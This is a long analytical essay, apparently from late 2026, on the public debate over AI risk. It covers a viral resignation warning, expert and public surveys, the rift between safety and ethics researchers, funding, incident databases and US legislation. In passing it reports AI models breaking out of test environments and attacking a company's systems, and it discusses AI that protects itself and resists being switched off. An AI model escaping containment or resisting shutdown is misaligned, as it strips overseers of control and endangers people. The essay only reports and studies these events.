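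Both sides of the AI risk debate organize publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting online video makers, including people who usually covered romance novels and climate change. In May, Tom's Hardware described a little-known news site that had sent Calvin an AI-generated interview request under the name of a reporter nobody could trace. The site had indirect ties to Leading the Future, the political committee that OpenAI's president helps fund. These reports make suspicion of Coxon's post reasonable, but they don't show that either side arranged it.

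### Why this warning outran the earlier ones

Coxon's message was not new, and better-known people had given it. The table uses Lichtenberg's figures for two earlier resignations.

| Who resigned | Views on X | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence | 6.1 million | May 2024, when data centers were barely a political issue |
| Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million in 48 hours | February 2026, as opinion was turning against data centers |
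| Jacob Coxon, of Anthropic | More than 150 million | September 2026, weeks after the models' break-outs |

Sharma is the most useful comparison. Sharma and Coxon both worked on AI at the same company and resigned with public warnings seven months apart, but Coxon's post got roughly 150 times as many views. Journalists' reasons to fear for their jobs can't have changed nearly that much in seven months. Expertise is also a poor explanation, since Sharma worked on safety and Coxon on training models. Coxon's financial sacrifice can't explain the early spread either, because the post already had 115 million views when Axios reported the sacrifice.

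Coxon told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", because of the break-outs. Warnings about losing control of AI had described something that might happen, but after the summer people could point to a company whose systems an AI had attacked. Coxon was also more specific, giving a date and saying that people would die, while Sharma had written that "the world is in peril".

Anger at the industry probably helped too. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents thought building data centers rapidly was not good, and 77% were worried about electricity rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that power bills and possible job losses had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. People who worry about their electricity bills may be quicker to believe that AI companies are reckless, even if they don't worry about extinction.

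Hubinger's reply gave journalists a serving senior employee who publicly agreed with the warning and attached a number to it, which they had lacked in the earlier resignations. Axios thought this made the warning "vastly more explosive". Source credibility therefore mattered, but Hubinger's mattered more than that of the researcher who resigned.

Chance may also have contributed. Lichtenberg cites the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, who described "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whatever the evidence. An early burst of attention can start a cascade almost at random, as easily for a true claim as for a false one. A single viral post is too little evidence to show how much of its spread was due to chance and how much to a receptive public.

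Journalists' stakes explain the coverage less well. The Journal, whose owner sells licenses to OpenAI, broke the story. Axios, whose local newsletters depend partly on OpenAI's money, covered it heavily, as did The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. According to Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the Times told listeners that Coxon's "rebellion" would "change everything". If employers' interests had been decisive, these outlets should have treated him differently from one another. There might still be finer differences, such as how often each outlet criticized OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but nobody has measured them.

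Audience demand is a better explanation, because most outlets other than the Journal took up the story after the post had already reached an enormous audience, so they knew readers wanted it. Forlini wrote that an AI warning had come up for the first time in her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology, when a friend who covers arts and culture asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". Reporters like her friend seem to have been part of the alarmed audience.

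### Risks the story carried and displaced

Bode argued that the story suited the AI industry by exaggerating what its software can do, distancing executives from their own decisions and distracting the public from worse problems. Bode said it also suited the press, which could chase clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power". The harms Bode thought deserved the attention instead included pollution, damage to workers and artists, and the use of AI to automate systems that already treat people badly.

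The charge about wealth is only partly convincing, because the coverage accused two of the world's most valuable private companies of gambling with people's lives shortly before they planned to sell shares. Bode could reply that a warning about 2030 hurts owners less than an investigation of what their companies do now. Bode also misdescribed the warning by claiming the press had told people that software was already conscious and about to kill everyone. Bode has a career interest in criticizing corporate power, having done so for years, and writes an independent newsletter that asks readers for paid subscriptions.

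Nobody has shown that other AI risks got less coverage in September. Their share of AI stories almost certainly fell because there were suddenly so many stories about extinction, but the number of stories about them could have stayed the same or risen. A researcher could check this by counting stories about job losses, discrimination and pollution in the same outlets in August, September and October.

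Misuse got more attention along with extinction, partly because Coxon discussed the two together. On television he warned that AI could use hacking, persuasion or biological weapons, and asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating at once. Axios wrote that "doom" covers both misuse and loss of control. These two dangers call for different precautions, such as restricting who can use a model to guard against misuse and testing whether it obeys its developers to guard against loss of control.

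Politicians also tied the warning to their own causes. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois used it to promote the AI safety law he had signed, which also protects workers who report concerns. Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a pause and then for distributing the AI companies' profits.

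## What experts in different fields fear most

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had a career interest in Jacob Coxon's warning. If such interests shape judgment, safety researchers should rate catastrophe as the greatest risk, ethics researchers discrimination, and labor economists job losses. Surveys fit the prediction about safety researchers but count against the one about economists. Nobody seems to have properly tested the prediction about ethics researchers.

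### Surveys of AI experts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults for Pew in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, which ranged from academic meetings on fairness to trade shows. The results include the shares of each group who were extremely or very concerned about four problems.

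| Problem | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Lost jobs | 25% | 56% |

Among those surveyed, 20% of experts and 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years.

The experts worried most about inaccurate output, a fault in their own products, which doesn't fit the idea that people who build AI play down its dangers. But more AI research could fix this fault, so worrying about it does little harm to their interests. They worried little about jobs, but apparently not because they felt their own were safe, since about half or more expected AI to reduce the number of software engineers.

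McClain and colleagues published differences by employer and gender but none by field. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The academics also had less confidence in government regulation, by 8 points. If that reflects a general distrust of institutions, about 13 points of the 21-point gap are specific to companies. An employer's interest could explain that remainder, but so could inside knowledge, since a company's staff see precautions that outsiders don't.

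The gap between male and female experts was even larger. Of the men, 63% thought AI would be good for the US over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. If ethics conferences attract more women than technical ones, a comparison of fields that ignored gender would be misleading. Pew's list of conferences includes NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the two main AI ethics conferences, so its researchers may be able to compare fields while accounting for gender.

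In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) grouped experts by the work they do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

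| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

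Safety researchers were much more worried, as career interest predicts. But every average for that group is a multiple of one seventh, so the figures probably come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had been through the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also paid for the study. The 1.7-point gap on the first statement is more than three times its random error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but such a small group, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent the field.

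In Field's survey, academics and engineers, who gain little from raising alarm, mostly agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Across all respondents, 77% agreed with that statement and 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Because the survey didn't ask about discrimination or lost jobs, it can't show whether safety researchers put catastrophe above other risks or worry more about AI in general.

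### Economists and lost jobs

Labor economists have the most to gain, in attention and grants, from fear of mass unemployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They were 69 leading economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy groups, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public.

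Respondents estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to most closely match the world in 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can finish coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" scenario, it outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Economists gave these two scenarios a combined probability of 61%, and the AI experts gave them 62%, so the two groups expected similar technology.

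The economists did not expect AI to cause mass unemployment by 2030. Their economic forecasts stayed close to existing trends, and the median respondent in every group expected only a small decline in the share of adults who are working or looking for work. But in the rapid scenario, to which the economists gave a 14% chance, they expected that share to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

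Career interest could also make economists cautious, because an economist who wrongly predicts mass unemployment loses standing. Economists remember many false alarms. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a 1978 BBC program that imagined a warehouse with no staff. Economists may have learned something true about technology from this history, or they may have become slow to notice an exception.

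In a 2026 survey of more than 100 economists and labor market experts, 57% expected downward pressure on the wages of college-educated workers over the next year, and 34% expected it for workers without a degree. The survey was sponsored by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-listing site. Economists have degrees themselves, but self-interest isn't needed to explain the difference, because AI is especially good at office work.

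### Specialists and generalist forecasters

Older studies compared specialists in AI risk with people who had no career in it. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for superforecasters and specialists in various dangers. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and extinction at 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

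The Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and had them work through the question together. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at machine learning conferences. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Most of them don't work on safety, so career interest would favor lower estimates. But only about a sixth of those invited responded, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. If none of the others shared the worry, the share among everyone invited would be about 7%.

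Such estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was several percent when people were asked for a percentage. When the researchers first showed people the odds of rare events, estimates were many thousands of times lower. The gap between two groups that answered the same question is therefore more reliable than either group's estimate.

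### Why specialists worry more

The gap may exist because specialists know more, because worried people choose the field, or because the field rewards worry with grants, jobs and attention.

Field favors differences in knowledge as the explanation for experts' disagreement about AI risk. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But worry may also lead people to read more about safety. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Respondents' views also hardly changed after they read a short passage about AI,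 whichever passage Field gave them. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so skeptics could claim to be better informed too.

Forecasting records are a fairer test of who knows more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the 2022 questions whose answers had become known by mid-2025, and finds specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. On AI, though, specialists have recently predicted the pace of progress better, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That somewhat supports the knowledge explanation, but someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people, which none of the 38 questions could settle.

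There is good evidence that people already worried about AI choose to specialize in it. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement treated AI as a grave danger long before ChatGPT, so many of these specialists were probably worried before they began their careers in the subject. Training programs for AI safety researchers also select worried people, since few would apply if they thought the danger was imaginary. MATS, a large program of this kind, accepts 4% to 7% of its applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in the field.

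Direct evidence that the field increases worry by rewarding it is hard to find. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important as colleagues thought. His default expectation is now that rapid progress will continue. The letter attributes this change to the models' improvement, but in the same period Berger also became solely responsible for an organization with a large AI program.

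Views from before and after a career in the field would help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Before entering | While in the field | After leaving for unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists know more | Average worry | Rises with learning | Stays high |
| Worried people choose the field | High worry | Changes little | Stays high |
| The field rewards worry | Average worry | Rises with rewards | Falls |

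Experts may worry more about their field's risks as their careers progress, either because they learn more or because worrying is rewarded. People who leave the field are the most informative for telling these explanations apart, since they keep the knowledge but lose the rewards. Some leave after they stop worrying, though, so the best cases would be people who left for another reason, such as their program closing.

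The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could provide some data on what experts in different fields fear. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. That wave covered science and medicine, including whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, so it is little help on what each group fears.

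Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the eighth wave asked about AI's overall effect on society and repeated a question from the first. If 5% of the panel's experts changed fields each year, then after three years about 40 people with earlier forecasts on record would have done so. That would be enough to detect a large change in worry but probably not a small one.

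### The quarrel over the pause letter

The two research communities that study AI's dangers quarreled openly in 2023. That March, a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a six-month pause cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, known as "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" had warned that large language models carry bias, have environmental costs and produce text that sounds meaningful but isn't. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that the letter's sensible proposals were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", and that the harms came from companies' present conduct, not from imagined digital minds.

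Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the ethics researchers' main objection the distraction argument. Money, talent and attention are limited, so concentrating on an unlikely catastrophe postpones justice for people whom AI harms now. Present harms are also easier to verify, and the company or agency responsible is usually clear. Some ethics researchers added that fear of losing control assumed AI far more capable than the systems then on sale. That criticism was reasonable in 2022, but it is weaker now that models have broken out of their test environments.

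Safety researchers reasonably replied that precautions have to come before proof because nobody can correct a mistake that ends humanity, whereas a court can release someone the police wrongly arrested. Even a small probability can matter, since the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a population of 8 billion. Critics can answer that an estimate so sensitive to a question's wording shouldn't decide where money goes.

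Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, the scoping argument, which is that engineers find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a model or its training. This is often true, but some of the remedies that ethics researchers propose don't involve changing a model. For example, a city can stop using a face-recognition system.

The quarrel was also over jurisdiction, Andrew Abbott's term for a profession's control over a kind of work. The letter cited a paper about language models' existing faults as evidence of a different problem, which specialists in powerful AI would be best placed to solve. The researchers who wrote the paper objected to this use of it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the wider struggle as one over attention, preparedness and funding, and over who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious"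 ethics. The winners would advise governments and train the next researchers.

These stakes don't make either side insincere. Google forced Gebru out in December 2020 in a dispute over the same paper, although the company said she had resigned. Someone protecting her career would have withdrawn the paper. Many safety researchers were already worried about extinction when the subject brought more ridicule than grants.

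The two sides also agreed on some remedies. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors supported the letter's call for watermarks that identify AI-generated material, which they had proposed themselves. Roytburg and Miller also cite "broad support" for the pause as common ground between the communities, but that is too generous, since prominent ethics researchers criticized the letter.

### Whether the two fields have converged

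Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1% joined people in the same community. The most connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that cooperation depends on a few individuals.

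The study's own checks make the divide between safety and ethics research look milder. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the top 1% of researchers were still on 52.9% of the paths, so most of that concentration is normal for a network of this shape. Within five co-author steps, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Of the researchers with at least two papers, 51% had a record that mixed the two fields' keywords, so many researchers work on both kinds of problem.

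Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers published up to July 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't show intent. A paper on a technical problem in robot navigation may have no reason to discuss discrimination.

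The other 163 papers are more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all of them by hand.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Sets its concerns alongside its own | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Combines the two fields' concerns | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing. This could reflect a contest over authority, in which the side that feels it is losing money and attention attacks more. It could also reflect how the fields work, since ethics researchers are often trained in disciplines where criticizing other scholars' assumptions is normal, and safety papers tend to report experiments.

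The AI safety and ethics fields show signs of converging. Ethics papers now study how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and both fields increasingly work on misuse. Both want more transparency and better tests, and papers from either field that discuss races between AI companies mostly agree that competition weakens precautions. A new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, brings the two communities together at its conference, but Roytburg and Miller note that its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

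The researchers who want to unite the fields have career interests too. Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to the new association, and a joint discipline would need people who know both literatures. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind, which would benefit from fewer attacks by academics. But the evidence for overlap doesn't depend on those interests, because anyone can check it against the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their data.

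### Who pays the experts

In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, as had a majority of those who worked on AI ethics. Tobacco companies had used research grants to improve their image and find friendly academics, and Abdalla and Abdalla argued that technology companies could do the same.

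The figures come from a few elite departments before the chatbot boom, and they explain little about why experts fear different things. If most professors in both groups take company money, the money can't account for the differences between them. It could still make both groups a little less critical of the companies, but a comparison within those departments wouldn't detect that.

AI safety funding comes from fewer donors and has grown fast. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical safety research in 2025, worth $157 million in all, which was over three times the $46 million it had given the year before. The 2025 total was less than a sixth of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, cites an overview on the forum LessWrong that called the organization "probably the largest funder of AI safety in the world", based on about $46 million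 in 2023.

Nobody knows exactly what share of the total this is. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of donors, counts Coefficient Giving's published grants but has no total for the unpublished ones. A full count would also have to include the AI companies' own spending on safety research.

AI companies now compete with donors for the same people. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient Giving tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large company. Safety researchers at these companies have an employer's interest as well as a career interest, and the two conflict because the researchers could lose their jobs if more advanced AI were banned. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is therefore more credible than the same statement from a researcher paid by a safety charity.

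Funding affects what researchers work on. Coefficient Giving's funding increase in 2025 followed a call for proposals that listed its priority research directions, so applicants had to propose something that fit. It is much less clear whether funding changes which risks researchers believe in. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list as an open question whether some funding sources encourage the fields to attack each other, and suggest that funding and lobbying may affect this hostility more than anything they measured.

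The sudden growth in 2025 allows a test much like the one for Tarbell's fellows, with rejected grant applicants as the comparison group. Coefficient Giving has the list of applicants, so an outside team would need its cooperation.

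## Effects on public opinion and on law

Ethics researchers argued in 2023 that talk of extinction would distract from people AI was already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people and found little evidence of such distraction among individual readers. But news coverage can influence lawmakers without changing public opinion, because counts of AI's harms rely heavily on news reports.

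### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, about AI's benefits, or nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the groups' headlines differed in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

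The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February, 3,000 Americans | May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
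| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible and, if anything, did the same for immediate harms. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In June the same rating rose slightly, and a drop of more than about 0.2 points was outside the margin of error. The May result may have been chance, or British readers may react differently, since half of the May sample was British and the June sample was all American.

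In June, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe. Hoes seems to have had no wish to defend warnings of extinction. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her describing them as "sci-fi doom". Her finding is more credible because it helped people she appeared to disagree with.

The experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the results can't show what months of coverage do. They came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one nine out of ten.

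*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the ethics researchers' main concerns. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so hearings on one AI risk leave less time for others.

### What news exposure does to opinion

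No other team appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments, but researchers have tested related effects. In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed the most believable. None of the forecasts meaningfully changed support for retraining or a universal basic income.

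A longer argument can have a large effect on people who want to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The audience was far from typical, however, because its median estimate was already 50% before the talk.

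The best evidence on ordinary news comes from the Netherlands. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same people repeatedly during 2023 and matched the news outlets they used with 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from those outlets. People with more exposure to this coverage learned sooner that ChatGPT existed. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the study's statistical model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure.

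Exposure had no significant effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The news did not become more negative during the year, and respondents became slightly more positive. The lack of a significant effect fits agenda-setting theory, which holds that news influences what people pay attention to more than what they conclude. The researchers estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits and couldn't know which articles they had read, which weakens the test somewhat.

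Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023 found that people were becoming less willing to accept decisions made by AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that news about chatbots' errors and biases probably played a major role, but does not test this. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, which covers the United States, also leaves open whether media exposure causes negative views.

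### American opinion since 2021

Americans have become much warier of AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. He included only surveys that recruited people at random, since polls that anyone can join may be badly biased. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The ratio of concerned to excited was almost six to one, up from about two to one in 2021, when Pew described AI slightly differently.

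The other surveys asked different questions but also found more negative than positive views. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

Pew did its survey more than two months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the September headlines can't explain that result. In 2021, most studies of coverage found it favorable or balanced, yet Americans were already more concerned than excited, which counts against the idea that the tone of the news set opinion.

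Partisan news doesn't explain much of the general concern, because 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The parties differ more on how serious they think the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in late September.

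International comparisons are harder to interpret, because a gloomy national mood could produce both negative coverage of AI and negative opinions about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of 37 countries in which negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the US, Egypt and Palestine. American newspapers are also more negative about AI than Indian or Chinese ones, but they are more negative in general. A Gallup scientist suggested that people who are already worried may carry that feeling over to AI.

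### What people fear most

Job loss ranks first among fears about AI in many polls, but the results depend heavily on the question. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over two decades, up from 64% in 2024. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Konduparty (2026) describes, 53% worried about someone in their household losing work. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), 23% were concerned about losing their own job to AI that year, or about a third of those with jobs. Most people who expect AI to destroy jobs apparently expect other people to lose theirs, or expect the losses to come later.

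Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But its analyst concluded that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own.

Anthropic's survey of almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025 found the same ranking, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that the public ranked the danger the company warns about below misuse. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 64% of respondents named job loss as a fear, 56% dependence on AI for thinking, and 52% misinformation.

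These answers can be compared with Allaham and colleagues' figures for the share of news stories about AI's harms that covered each subject between 2022 and 2024.

| Risk | Share of harm stories | Public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs, with other economic and environmental harms | 37% (US) | Highest in Anthropic's survey, 64% |
| Misuse | 31% (US) | Above AI acting on its own |
| Misinformation | 20% (US) | 52% in Anthropic's survey |
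| Over-reliance on AI and loss of independence | 9% (six countries) | Second highest in Anthropic's survey, 56% |
| Catastrophe | 7% (27 countries) | Below misuse, though 73% are concerned |

Jobs, misuse and catastrophe rank in the same order in both columns. Three items have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. The match also doesn't show that the news caused the worry, since editors may be following their readers, and both respond to the same events, such as layoffs and voice-cloning frauds.

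Dependence on AI doesn't fit the pattern. Newspapers covered it less than any other category of risk, but it was the public's second-largest fear. Coverage may have increased by the time of the survey, especially after reports about teenagers and chatbots. People may also have noticed the problem themselves, as teachers did when students handed in essays written by chatbots.

Pollsters influence the ranking too, because people can choose only from the answers they are given. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll that asked people for their greatest concern as AI improves. The top answers were higher electricity costs (29%), blackouts (24%) and job loss (21%). A pollster could use that list to get a headline about data centers, but would get one about jobs if the electricity answers were left out.

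A better test of the news's effect on opinion would use the Dutch method around the events of September 2026. Researchers would need people whose opinions and reading habits they had recorded in August, and could then check whether those whose outlets covered Coxon most heavily changed their views most. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll from that month in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but a single poll can't separate the effect of the coverage from that of everything else that summer.

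### How news reports become official counts

Newsrooms' choices can also reach officials through databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database began in 2020 and collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Volunteers submit reports and editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans news articles automatically and uses language models to pick out incidents and hazards. A story passes through several stages on its way into a government report:

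1. An AI system harms someone, and the person finds out that AI was involved.
2. The victim, a lawyer or a campaigner tells a reporter, or a reporter discovers the case.
3. An editor decides to publish the story.
4. A volunteer or a program finds the article, which is easier if it is in English and free to read.
5. The database records an incident and assigns it to a category.
6. Analysts add up the entries, and officials cite the totals as evidence of which harms are common or growing.

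Cases drop out at every stage. Voice-cloning fraud is likely to remain, because the victim knows what happened and the story is dramatic. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. Famous cases also leave far more records. Allaham and colleagues found 2,724 articles about 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database, an average of about five each.

Incident totals can also rise because reporters are paying more attention. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 cited 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Harm probably increased because AI was in far wider use, but more journalists were also looking for it.

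The differences between outlets give a rough idea of how much the choice of sources could distort the totals. Left-leaning American outlets published about as many articles on misuse as on economic and environmental harms, while right-leaning ones published about 1.7 times as many on misuse. A monitor that switched from left-leaning to right-leaning outlets would therefore record a rise of about 70% in the ratio of misuse articles to economic and environmental ones, even if nothing in the world had changed. The gaps between countries are about as large.

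The true distortion could be much larger, because this comparison misses incidents that no newsroom covered. Matching the database against a separate list, such as complaints to a government agency, would help estimate how many there are. Suppose reporters covered 10 of 100 fraud victims who complained, and 1 of 100 people who complained about hiring software. The press would then have covered about 10% of the frauds and 1% of the hiring cases. If the database held 200 incidents of each kind, the real numbers would be about 2,000 frauds and 20,000 unfair rejections. This method assumes that people who complain are no more likely than others to talk to reporters, which is doubtful.

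A count of past harms is little help in judging the risk of extinction, however great the danger is, because an event that has never happened can't be counted as an incident. The OECD includes hazards as well as incidents, which allows for future dangers, but its monitor also lists Coxon's resignation.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to officials, who can then learn about them without relying on journalists. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. But companies have an interest in deciding that an incident wasn't serious, so officials would still need news coverage as a check.

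Incident counts are only one influence on officials, and there is little direct evidence of how often they have changed a law. A single sympathetic victim at a hearing probably sways officials more than the total number of incidents in a category.

### What lawmakers took up

American lawmakers responded to almost every AI risk in 2025 and 2026, but some responses were much stronger than others. The table groups the main measures by the primary risk each addresses and gives their status in early December 2026.

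| Measure | Main risk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' safety controls in general | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Dangerous frontier models, through misuse or loss of control | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Proposed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk, including weapons | Law |
| Federal Take It Down Act, 2025, and state deepfake laws | Misuse, especially sexual images | Law |
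| State chatbot laws, such as California's SB 243, 2025 | Present harms to users, especially children | Law |
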